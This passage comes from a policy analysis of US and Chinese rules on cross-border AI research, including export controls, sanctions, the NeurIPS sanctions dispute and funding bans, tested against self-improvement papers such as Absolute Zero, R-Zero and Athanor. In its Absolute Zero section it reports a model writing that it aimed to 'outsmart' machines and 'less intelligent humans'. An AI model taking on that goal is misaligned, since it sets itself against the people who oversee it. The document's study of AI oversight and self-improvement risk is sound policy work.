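Parameters are the numbers in a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would just pass the threshold. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, which a well-funded university group might be able to train, would fall short by a factor of about 2,400, so the control was never likely to affect many academic co-authors.

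The control also had large exceptions, which another firm, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, summarised. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if it exceeded the threshold. The control would therefore have loosened automatically as open models improved. A licence exception also let American companies send weights to most countries, but not to those under an arms embargo, such as China.

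Companies never had to comply with the rule, because in May 2025, days before the main deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it and planned to rescind it. The rule was still legally in effect a year later, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Commerce rescinded it in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. The rescission should remove the control on model weights along with the rest of the rule.

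Commerce hasn't replaced it with another general control on weights. The November rule restricts Chinese companies' access to computing power. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre in any country if it will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Data centres that already provide such services have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule could affect a joint paper if the Chinese partner is a company that rents American chips in Malaysia for the experiments, but it wouldn't stop the partners from sharing the method.

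Commerce can also control one company's models by letter. On 12 June 2026 it sent an "is-informed" letter to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could receive the company's Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Commerce withdrew the requirement on 30 June in a second letter, which expressly covered deemed exports.

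The first letter went further than the ordinary deemed-export rule, because chatbot users receive text, not weights or source code. Mayer Brown called it unprecedented to apply export controls to a model and to providing access to it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

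Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that such orders weaken American AI because foreign customers learn not to rely on it. They also warn that a ban on foreign nationals would lock out most of the engineers at American laboratories, because up to 70% of the technical staff at leading ones are foreign-born. The first argument is plausible, though they overstate some of their evidence. They describe a Chinese laboratory's release of a new open model the day after the ban as a response to it, but a model can't be trained overnight, so at most the marketing was a response. The 70% figure also includes citizens and green-card holders, who aren't foreign persons under export law. The ban would still have kept many Chinese doctoral graduates from working on the models they had been hired to build.

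### Sanctions and informational materials

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs most American sanctions. The ban on doing business with anyone on its Specially Designated Nationals list covers services as well as money and goods. OFAC can fine people for honest mistakes, which makes lawyers cautious.

Congress has limited these powers to protect the exchange of ideas. The Berman Amendment of 1988, which Congress widened in 1994, bars the president from using the main sanctions statute to block the import or export of "information or informational materials", including publications, films and photographs. Americans can therefore generally buy a journal from a sanctioned organisation or send the organisation a published paper. The protection doesn't extend to information that certain export controls cover or that espionage law forbids people to share.

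OFAC has read the exemption narrowly, as covering finished works but not help with creating or substantially changing them. In 2004, according to Caixin Global (2026), the office clarified that Americans could do normal peer review and copyediting for a sanctioned party, but that substantial rewriting or co-authorship could be a prohibited service. Later that year OFAC issued general licences that let Americans collaborate on publications with authors in Cuba, Iran and Sudan, but those licences concerned country-wide embargoes, not individual Chinese companies.

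Export controls and sanctions treat unfinished manuscripts in nearly opposite ways. Under the export rules, a researcher may send an unfinished manuscript to a foreign co-author because they intend to publish it. Under OFAC's interpretation of the sanctions rules, the researcher takes a risk if the co-author's employer is on the sanctions list, because he or she is helping to create something that doesn't exist yet. Once the paper is published, the researcher can freely send it to the same employer.

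Few academic collaborations run into this problem, because the Specially Designated Nationals list mostly contains people and businesses that researchers don't write papers with. Finding out which sanctions list applies is harder in practice.

### NeurIPS and the wrong link

On 23 March 2026 the American foundation that runs NeurIPS published that year's conference handbook, which tied submissions to compliance with sanctions. The handbook linked to an OFAC search tool that covered more restrictions than the conference had to follow, according to The Transmitter. The Wire China (2026) reported that the tool's database listed dozens of Chinese organisations, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* said the policy effectively banned submissions from Huawei and the chip maker SMIC.

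OFAC's tool searches several lists, including one of Chinese military and surveillance companies whose shares Americans may not trade. That restriction does not cover reviewing papers by the companies' employees, but a search for "Huawei" would have returned a match.

Chinese organisations reacted within days. On 25 March the China Computer Federation, the country's main professional society for computer scientists, called on researchers not to submit papers and to stop reviewing. Jiang Nan, an associate professor at the University of Illinois, declined to review for the first time since 2020, according to Caixin Global. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), which The Star describes as China's largest professional body for scientists and engineers, stopped funding travel to the conference. The same day, CAST published a commentary accusing the organisers of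 "political sycophancy".

By 27 March the organisers had narrowed the rule to the Specially Designated Nationals list. NeurIPS (2026) apologised and blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers. It said it had never meant to restrict participation beyond what the law required, and that its corrected policy matched those of other international conferences. That explanation is believable, since the conference had little to gain from excluding researchers in the country that contributes the most papers. Even the corrected rule may be stricter than necessary for papers, because OFAC accepts ordinary peer review. But a conference also registers people, takes their fees and gives them a platform, and those services are harder to fit under the exemption.

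The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) announced in its *Statement* (2026) that researchers could no longer list papers from NeurIPS 2026 as representative achievements when applying for its projects. Some reports said that CAST would no longer recognise NeurIPS papers at all, but it would still recognise their academic influence if China's national societies had evaluated them fairly. CAST is not China's main research funder, so a professor could lose a travel grant and a line on some applications without losing a career. The China Computer Federation may have more influence, because many Chinese universities use its ranking of conferences when they hire and promote people.

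CAST doesn't appear to have publicly withdrawn its measures after the apology. It is unclear how many Chinese researchers stayed away, and finding out would require comparing the number of submissions by country with 2025. Some organisers from Chinese institutions did not join the boycott. In late November, a week before the conference was due to open in Sydney, its organising committee still included a tutorial chair from Peking University and a chair from the Chinese company Ant Group.

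### Limits on the Chinese side

China's government restricts its AI researchers in other ways, although the evidence comes mostly from press reports with unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that American authorities might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Around the same time, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had been made to hand over their passports. If these accounts are right, Americans can't easily meet some of the Chinese researchers they would most like to work with.

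China also has export controls, and since 2020 its catalogue of restricted technologies has included some AI techniques, such as text analysis and personalised recommendation. In 2023 CNKI, China's largest academic database, cut off many foreign subscribers' access to dissertations and conference proceedings. Yet Chinese companies give away the weights of some of the world's best open models and publish detailed papers about them. The Chinese government seems more willing to let companies share methods and models abroad than to let the people who made them travel.

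### Senator Hawley's bill

The American exemptions remain in place partly because Congress hasn't removed them. On 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. The bill would bar Americans from conducting AI research and development in China or with Chinese organisations, trading AI technology with China, and investing in Chinese AI.

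The bill would apply regardless of who funded the research, so it could stop a Google researcher from writing a paper with a colleague in Beijing, which no funder's rule can do. Its import ban could also make it illegal to download a Chinese model. The bill went to a Senate committee and doesn't appear to have moved since. Unless Congress passes it first, it will lapse in early January 2027.

A law like this would face a constitutional challenge because it would stop people from sharing ideas that the government has neither classified nor funded. The best-known precedent comes from an earlier attempt to control a technology by restricting descriptions of it.

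### Bernstein and the right to publish code

In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to publish the code with a paper explaining it. The State Department, which then treated strong encryption as a weapon, told him he needed an export licence. Bernstein sued in 1995, arguing that the First Amendment protected his code as speech.

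In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with him by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. It therefore considered the licensing scheme a prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking, which American courts rarely accept. It objected in particular to officials' almost unlimited discretion and to the lack of prompt review by a court.

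The decision is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. Commerce then relaxed the encryption rules in January 2000, and the court never ruled again. Later that year, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, a different appeals court held that source code is protected speech. The export regulations still reflect the dispute, as they exclude a printed book of encryption code but can cover the same code on a disk.

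How far the First Amendment argument would protect AI research depends on what the government tried to control. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint". They were looking for lawful ways to constrain dangerous AI, so they had an incentive to understate this obstacle. If they are right, a written description of Daniel's training method would be among the hardest things to suppress.

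Courts can still impose prior restraints. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. Officials might win a similar order against a specific AI result if they could show that publishing it would cause grave and immediate harm. A rule covering all joint AI research with China would be much harder to justify, because most of that research carries no such danger.

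Lawyers disagree about whether model weights count as speech. One article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that *Bernstein* doesn't cover weights because they "function solely as machine-readable instructions", whereas people read source code. Another Lawfare article replies that language models are models of expression and have a clear claim to be pure speech. The first view seems stronger for a file that no human can read. But a scientist who releases weights so that others can check a published result is using them to make an argument, and a court might treat that differently from a company releasing a product.

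Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that the question is unsettled, but that any licensing system for weights should have First Amendment protections. The problems the *Bernstein* panel identified suggest that these protections might be clear criteria, quick decisions and prompt access to a judge. The June order to Anthropic made little public provision for any of them. It took effect the evening it arrived, and the government didn't release the text, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out.

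## Two self-improvement papers tested against the rules

Daniel and his training method are fictional, but in 2025 two groups of researchers published methods much like his. In both, a language model writes its own practice problems and learns from trying to solve them.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is an ordinary US–China co-authored paper. It lists seven authors at Tsinghua University, two at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and two at Pennsylvania State University.

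The other paper, *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), is harder to classify. It lists no address in China. Eight of its nine authors listed Tencent's AI laboratory in Seattle, and three of those eight also listed an American university (Washington University in St. Louis, the University of Maryland or the University of Texas at Dallas). The ninth listed only Washington University. A count by address would treat the paper as purely American, although most of its authors worked in a Chinese company's laboratory.

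### Absolute Zero: tasks that a computer can check

In Absolute Zero, one model plays two roles, proposer and solver. A round goes like this:

1. The proposer sees a few of its earlier tasks and writes a different one, consisting of a short Python program and an input for it.
2. A computer runs the program. It rejects the task if the program crashes, uses software packages that could do damage, or gives different outputs in two runs. Otherwise the output becomes the correct answer.
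3. The solver sees part of the task and supplies the rest. It may have to predict the output, or find an input that produces a given output.
4. The computer checks the solver's answer by running the program again or comparing outputs.
5. Training adjusts the model on its results in both roles, and the next round begins.

In a third type of task, the solver writes the program itself. It is given a short description and half of a set of example inputs and outputs, and its program has to work on the other half.

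The solver earns 1 for a correct answer and loses points for wrong or badly formatted ones. The proposer's reward depends on how the solver does:

proposer's reward = 1 − share of attempts that succeed (or 0 if all or none succeed)

If the solver tries a task eight times and succeeds twice, the proposer's reward is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. If it succeeds six times, the reward is 0.25. The formula therefore gives the highest reward for the hardest tasks the solver can sometimes complete, although Zhao and colleagues describe the goal as tasks of moderate difficulty.

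The researchers supplied a single example task, a program that returns its input unchanged, and say the model could have started without it. "Zero data" describes only this stage of training, because they started from Qwen2.5 models, which Alibaba had already trained on a vast amount of human writing and code.

The version built on the 7-billion-parameter coding model raised its average score on maths and coding tests from 40.2 to 50.4. This was 1.8 points above the best comparable model, which was trained on 57,000 problems collected by people. Most of the gain was in maths, where the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though the self-improvement training used only code. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. Three sizes from one model family are weak evidence that the trend would continue.

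The model's benefit from learning to set its own tasks is less clear. With the general 7-billion-parameter model, training only the solver gave a final score of 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full method. The full method gained 7 points over the starting model, so training the proposer accounted for about a fifth of the improvement, and practising on tasks with reliable answers accounted for the rest.

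One version, built on Meta's Llama model, wrote while reasoning that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this an "uh-oh moment" and acknowledged that they hadn't addressed how to manage such systems safely, though a strange passage from a small model isn't evidence of a plan. NeurIPS accepted *Absolute Zero* as a poster in 2025.

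### R-Zero: answers by majority vote

R-Zero uses two copies of the same base model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them, and trains them in turn. Because a computer can't check most maths questions just by running them, R-Zero treats the Solver's most common answer as correct.

The Challenger's instructions, which people wrote, ask for a new competition problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. For each question, the Solver gives ten answers, and the Challenger earns most when half of them agree:

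Challenger's reward = 1 − 2 × |share of answers that agree − ½|

R-Zero lowers this reward for questions that resemble others in the same batch. After training, the Challenger writes 8,000 questions and the Solver again answers each one ten times. R-Zero keeps a question only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the most common answer.

Four questions are enough to show how this works. (In the real system, the questions that train the Challenger and those that train the Solver come from separate batches. The rewards below ignore the repetition penalty.)

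| Question | Answers matching the most common one | Challenger's reward | Would the Solver train on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 0 | No, it is too easy |
| B | 6 of 10 | 0.8 | Yes |
| C | 5 of 10 | 1.0 | Yes |
| D | 2 of 10 | 0.4 | No, it is too hard or badly worded |

Suppose the most common answer to question B is 12. During training the Solver answers B five more times, giving 12 three times and 15 twice. Each 12 earns a reward of 1 and each 15 earns 0, so the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. The training method compares each answer with that average:

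for each 12: (1 − 0.6) ÷ 0.49 = +0.82

for each 15: (0 − 0.6) ÷ 0.49 = −1.22

The Solver becomes more likely to answer 12 and less likely to answer 15, even if 15 is correct.

The majority answer is often wrong. Huang and colleagues checked the majority answers to 200 questions from each round against those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they assumed was always right. The majority answers were correct 79% of the time in the first round but only 63% in the third. In a separate check using Google's Gemini, accuracy fell from 71% in the first round to 42% in the fourth, when the trained model's maths score also dropped.

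Wrong answers may not be the main reason for that drop. A much smaller model began to get worse when about 71% of its majority answers were still correct. The researchers suspect that a model trained only on its own output also loses variety and amplifies its own biases. Their loop stopped improving the model after three rounds, far short of runaway self-improvement.

R-Zero raised the average maths score of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base from 42.58 to 49.07 before stalling. With an untrained Challenger, the score reached only 44.36, so learning to write questions seems to have mattered more here than in Absolute Zero. The model also improved by 7.54 points on general reasoning tests, although it had practised mainly on maths.

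Huang and colleagues don't report how many chips they used or for how long. The Solver produced 80,000 answers in each round to label the questions, but the training took at most 15 steps for the Solver and five for the Challenger, on models with no more than 8 billion parameters. A well-equipped university group could probably run that. Absolute Zero used 384 examples in each training step, and its larger models were still improving after 200 steps.

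### What has overtaken them

Both methods are early examples in what is now a large field. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a July 2026 survey, counted 340 papers on methods that improve a model by training it on its own output or feedback, 69% of which appeared that year.

Three papers from 2026 remove limits of the 2025 methods. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* gets results competitive with R-Zero's in less than half the time, without training a Challenger. *J-Zero* trains a judge alongside the other two roles, which extends the loop to tasks with no single correct answer. *MM-Zero* adds a third role that writes code to draw pictures, so a model can train on images it generates.

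*Terminal-RSI* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which shares two researchers with R-Zero, applies a related idea to a 27-billion-parameter agent that works through a computer's command line. The agent alternates between reinforcement learning and learning from rewritten versions of its own successful attempts. After four stages, it scored 86.52% on version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a standard test, but 19.84% on version 4.0.

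A bigger change is that AI agents can now run the training themselves. In R-Zero, people designed the loop and the model wrote the questions. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the research decisions to a team of four Claude Opus 5.5 agents. The agents started from Qwen3-4B-Base, which R-Zero also used. They chose the data, wrote and modified the training programs, read the results and decided what to try next. People ran the campaign but gave no research advice.

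After 104 hours the agents had raised the model's average on six tasks from 15.9 to 67.3. Alibaba's own finished version of the model scored 66.5. On a second set of tests, which the agents didn't know existed, their model scored 48.2 and Alibaba's 47.9. The agents had 32 chips, so the campaign used at most

32 chips × 104 hours = 3,328 chip-hours

and cost about $12,000, including the agents' own running costs.

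Zhou and colleagues call this a weaker form of recursive self-improvement, which is fair, since the agents trained a much smaller model and not their own successor. The agents mostly recombined known methods and rarely checked whether the answers in their training data were correct. Much of that data, which was public, came from stronger models. Even so, the agents did work that a specialist team would normally do.

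Six of the eight researchers behind Athanor listed ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, as an affiliation, and the other two were at Duke University and the University of Chicago. Two of the six also listed an American university, Duke or Virginia Tech. Athanor is more advanced than Absolute Zero and R-Zero, but those two make a clearer test of the rules. As of July 2026, the Pentagon had listed the company involved in R-Zero but not the leading Chinese university involved in Absolute Zero.

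### The rules applied

Both 2025 papers came out before the Pentagon's ban took effect that October, so the table applies the rules as if the same people were starting the same projects in early December 2026.

| Rule | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | What it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure forms | Apply to a Penn State author who is senior/key personnel on a federal proposal | Apply to a university author in the same position | The author lists posts, money or computing time from the partner, and the research can go ahead |
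| Talent-programme test | Applies to the same author, but co-authorship alone passes | Applies to the same author, who would need to check the terms of any paid Tencent post | An author with a malign contract has to end it or go without the grant |
| Pentagon ban (in force) | Tsinghua doesn't trigger it, but the Beijing institute needs its own check | Tencent's place on the 1260H list doesn't trigger it, because the ban uses the 1286 list | The Pentagon can't fund work with a partner on the 1286 list |
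| NSF ban (proposed) | Would apply if either Beijing partner is on one of the 12 lists | Would apply if Tencent's listing covers its Seattle laboratory | The university authors give up the NSF money or the partner |
| White House budget office rule (proposed, on hold until 11 December) | Would apply, because the partners are in China | Unclear, because the laboratory is in the United States | Federal money can't pay for the joint work without special permission |
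| NIH foreign component rule | Applies to an NIH grantee, because much of the work is in Beijing | Probably doesn't apply, because every address is American | The grantee needs NIH's approval first |
| NASA's Wolf Amendment | Applies to a NASA grantee | Depends on whether NASA treats the laboratory as Chinese-owned | NASA money can't pay for the joint work |
| Export controls | Exempt research that the authors intend to publish | Same | Nothing, unless the authors withhold something or use a company's secrets |
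| Sanctions | Apply only if an author's employer is on the Specially Designated Nationals list | Same | Writing together could be illegal, though sharing the finished paper would not be |

The first seven rows matter only to researchers who have or want federal money. Neither paper's main text acknowledges a grant, but this is only weak evidence that none was involved, because a doctoral student paid from a grant may not mention it in every paper. If an NSF grant had supported one of the Penn State authors, the university would have to work out whether the grant had also paid for part of the collaboration. The NIH and NASA rows are unlikely to apply, since neither agency has an obvious reason to fund training a model on programming puzzles.

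Whether the rules allow a federally funded project can depend on whether a co-author's employer is listed. Suppose the seven Tsinghua authors had done the same work, with the same proposer, solver and Python checks, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University instead. The Pentagon could have funded Penn State's share in June 2026 under its list at the time, but not in August, because it added Shanghai Jiao Tong in July.

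Tencent was already on the Pentagon's company list when R-Zero appeared, but the listing would have mattered only for funding from the few programmes closed to companies on it. Under NSF's planned ban, the listing could matter for any NSF grant.

### Whether a laboratory in Seattle counts as Chinese

The answer for R-Zero depends on the rule, because each rule uses a different test. NIH's foreign component rule depends on where the work is done or where the researcher's employer is, so a project done entirely in Seattle and St. Louis looks domestic. The Wolf Amendment depends on ownership, so a Seattle address is a much weaker defence. NSF's ban would depend on the employer. If NSF decided that listing Tencent also covers its American offices, the Seattle laboratory would be as restricted as one in Shenzhen. If only the named parent company counted, a listed company could keep working with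 NSF grantees through a subsidiary.

Three of the R-Zero researchers listed both Tencent and an American university as affiliations. If Tencent employed them as interns, then under the broader reading, NSF's ban on working with a listed organisation's employees would apply to them too. A professor in St. Louis could then be unable to use an NSF grant to work with a doctoral student from her own department until the internship ended. She could still supervise the student's work if other money paid for it.

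Export law applies a different test, whether the researchers intend to publish. If they always intended to publish R-Zero's method and code, they could send both from Seattle to Tencent's headquarters without a licence. But if Tencent kept an improved version secret for its products, it would have to check whether sending that version to headquarters required a licence.

Athanor raises the same questions about ByteDance, and another about access to American models, because its agents ran on Claude Opus 5.5, a commercial model from Anthropic. The Commerce Department's short-lived order of June 2026 covered two other Anthropic models. A similar order for Opus 5.5 could have stopped the project by cutting off its agents, regardless of who funded the work or where the researchers were. The exemption for published research wouldn't have helped, because the team needed access to the model as well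 as permission to share a method.

### What remained possible

If the rules had kept these researchers apart, each side could still have published alone. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong et al., 2026), from Jilin University in China and King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, describes agents that rewrite their own program without testing each new version on real tasks. The Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu and universities in mainland China and Hong Kong, with no American partner, built a system for automated training. *ImproveAnyTask* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) reports that the system raised a small Qwen model's scores by an average of 17.45 points across 13 tasks, using the equivalent of eight chips for at most a day per run.

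American work also goes on separately. Meta has made public the code for *Hyperagents* (2026), in which agents can edit the procedure they use to improve themselves. Alibaba has done the same for *EvoTrainer* (2026), in which an agent revises both a model's training recipe and the tools it uses to diagnose problems. Researchers in either country can read both sets of code.

Private funding also lets researchers avoid the funders' rules. Tencent's laboratory needed no federal grant to work on R-Zero. Weco AI, a private company, developed the research agent that rewrites its own code in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026). University groups have less freedom, because NSF's plan would make their senior researchers choose between NSF money and support from a listed company.

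Released code and models may be the hardest route to close. Zhao and colleagues published their code, trained models and logs, along with an appendix on failed attempts, which usually only collaborators hear about. An American student could download everything and repeat the experiment without contacting the authors. That almost certainly wouldn't count as collaboration under any of the bans, even if the Pentagon listed Tsinghua.

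*R-Zero* appeared three months after *Absolute Zero*, cited it, and replaced its Python checker with a majority vote. The two papers share no authors or institutions. *Dr. Zero* (2026) adapted the two-role design for agents that search for information, and *LongZero* (2026) drew on both 2025 papers for its work on reasoning over long documents.

R-Zero also depended on products from both countries. Its researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen models, tested the method on models derived from Meta's Llama, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade the answers. The paper lists no co-author from any of the three companies.

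## Whether these rules could govern cross-border self-improvement research

To govern self-improvement research across the US–China border, a rule would need five features:

- a trigger tied to the research activity, so that it applies because of what a project does
- reach over the people who do most of the work, including company staff
- a way for officials to find out about breaches
- a penalty that matters to those people
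- some limit on leakage, meaning the same work going ahead in China or reaching China through publication.

None of the existing measures has all five.

| Measure | Triggered by the research? | Reaches companies? | How officials learn of breaches | Penalty | Limits leakage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution for theft or false statements | No | Yes, for theft | Tips and investigations | Prison | Only of stolen secrets |
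| Disclosure forms | No | No | Published papers, tips | Lost grants, damages | No |
| Talent-programme rule | No | No | Inspection of contracts | Lost grants, damages | No |
| List-based bans | No | Only if they take federal research money | Author lists, audits | Lost grants, damages | Slightly |
| Export controls | Partly, since they can name a technology | Yes | Company records, tips | Fines, prison | Only for unpublished work |

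Of these rules, export controls come closest to governing cross-border self-improvement research. The Commerce Department can add a technology to its control list, and in June 2026 it used a letter to restrict one company's models. LawAI, a think tank on AI law, criticised the government for relying on powers "not designed with anything like frontier AI systems in mind". Even a control written for self-improvement research would stop applying to a method once a researcher published it, unless Commerce also narrowed the exemption for published work. Narrowing that exemption would invite a First Amendment challenge.

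### The case for using award terms

A funder can change its award terms without waiting for Congress, which is probably faster than passing a statute. NSF planned to bring in its new guidance about three months after publishing the draft, though objections delayed it. The talent rule reached NSF's new awards almost two years after Congress passed it.

Universities also have staff who screen foreign partners, as the Pentagon's audits in August showed. They could ask every applicant whether a project lets a model train itself. They would need technical help to judge the answers, since they can check whether Fudan is on a list but may not know what a proposer and a solver do. NSF could begin with its TRUST reviews and its power under the CHIPS and Science Act to ask about foreseeable risks.

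The United States has used funding conditions to stop particular experiments before. In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread among mammals. It asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department replaced it with case-by-case review.

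### How the pathogen rules work

The White House's 2024 policy on dangerous pathogen research is the most developed American example of a funding rule based on what an experiment does. It has two categories. The first covers research that could easily be misused, and a project falls into it if it meets three conditions:

covered project = a listed agent or toxin + a listed outcome + a judgment that someone could directly misuse the results

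The listed outcomes include making an agent more harmful, easier to spread or resistant to treatment. The second category covers work expected to produce a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, for instance by making a virus better at spreading between people.

The lead researcher assesses the project first. If it seems to qualify, a university committee reviews it and writes a plan to reduce the risk, which the funder must approve. Projects in the second category also go to a panel at the federal department level. The reviewers can ask for changes, such as a safer strain, or refuse funding.

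On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research. It ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China and other countries of concern, and suspended funding for such work in the United States until a new policy was ready. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and the order defines it as dangerous if it seeks or achieves any of seven listed outcomes and could have significant consequences for society.

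The enforcement terms for federal life-science awards would suit an AI rule well. Recipients must agree that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them. That makes it harder to argue, as Feng Tao did in his criminal case, that a false answer affected no decision, though a court could still accept that argument. Recipients must also certify that they don't take part in or fund prohibited research abroad, even with money from other sources. A violation by one researcher can count against the employer, and the government can bar either from life-science grants for up to five years.

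The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but the office missed the deadline. Meanwhile, NIH had to apply the order's broad definition to its existing grants. In July 2025, *Science* reported that the agency had suspended dozens of pathogen studies, including work on tuberculosis. Some scientists objected that their experiments posed no pandemic risk. An AI rule written in a hurry could also be too broad, because a phrase like "a model that improves itself" describes a lot of ordinary machine learning.

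Privately funded work is the biggest gap in the pathogen rules. The 2024 policy applies through federal awards, so a company that takes no federal money can ignore it. The 2025 order calls for a strategy on research without federal funding, including proposals for new laws if existing powers are not enough.

Biology has a partial safeguard that AI lacks. Anyone in the United States who possesses certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the government, whoever pays for the work, and can face prison for failing to do so. A pathogen experiment also needs physical samples and a secure laboratory, which inspectors can visit, while the student in Michigan who wants to repeat Absolute Zero needs only a download and some rented chips.

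The pathogen model shows that a funder can define an experiment, set up reviewers and impose a serious penalty, but it is much less useful for regulating private companies or work abroad.

### The work inside companies

The best public evidence on AI-driven research inside a company comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

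METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Read simply, that means:

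speed without the AI contribution = 1 + (20% of the extra 1) = 1.2 times the old rate

These numbers are uncertain. The benchmark data gave a central estimate of 1.9, but other analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Much of the effect may also come from engineers working faster with AI tools, which falls short of a model training its successor with little human input. Still, the effect is large enough to suggest that a rule covering only university research would miss much of what people worry about.

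Very little of this work would show up in a search of published papers. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed the redactions at information that could speed up other developers. NIH's practice of checking papers against grant documents can't detect unpublished training runs.

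Inspectors with good access may still disagree with a company about whether its models have crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If METR and Anthropic can't settle that question with internal data, a grant officer reading a fifteen-page proposal will find it harder.

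Universities also have far less computing power. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the research group Epoch AI studied about 500 machines and found that companies' share of the total computing power rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The dataset covers only a fraction of the world's AI chips and is more than a year old. Given how much companies have spent since, their share has probably grown.

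The gap matters less for some methods than for others. Athanor, in which a team of AI agents trained a small model, used at most 3,328 chip-hours. If each chip could do 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, the training used at most

3,328 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 = 1.2 × 10^22 operations

That is about 1/8,000 of the 10^26-operation threshold in the abandoned control on model weights. The figure excludes the computing used by the Claude agents, which ran on Anthropic's model. A university can therefore do original research on self-improvement with far less computing than companies use to train their best models.

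A rule limited to joint papers would cover only a small part of even the academic work. The Pentagon and NSF pay for about 52% of university computer science research, and about 14% of American AI papers had a Chinese co-author in the Web of Science data. If joint papers were spread evenly across funders, the overlap would be

52% × 14% = about 7%

The true share could be higher or lower than 7%, because the paper count ends in 2019 and includes company authors. I would be surprised if better data brought it close to a majority. A list-based ban would cover less than the overlap, since many Chinese partners aren't listed.

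### Whether academic ideas make up the difference

A supporter of funding rules can reply that limiting universities would eventually slow companies too, because companies build on academic ideas. There is good evidence that companies do build on them. Stanford researchers developed FlashAttention, which speeds up language model training, and direct preference optimisation, a simpler way to train models on human judgments. Both spread quickly through industry. In 2022, Stanford and Google researchers also published STaR, an early method in which a model learns from its own successful reasoning.

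The second half is weaker. Companies already have these ideas, and much of the research that builds on them is now private. Anthropic's redactions suggest that it knows things about speeding up AI research that its competitors can't find in journals. Cutting off academic work might deprive companies of a future method, but nobody can say which one or how long companies would take to find it themselves.

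The reply also doesn't justify singling out joint papers. If a dangerous idea can spread from a university to a company, it can do so from a laboratory in Pennsylvania with no Chinese partner. If the argument holds, it supports a rule for all federally funded self-improvement research, wherever the co-authors live.

Leakage is harder still to prevent, since R-Zero quickly borrowed from Absolute Zero. A ban on joint work would mostly cut off the unpublished know-how that collaborators share. That might delay a particular group, but it would also leave American researchers knowing less about what their Chinese counterparts are doing, which would make it harder to judge how fast the field is moving.

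### The cost to joint safety research

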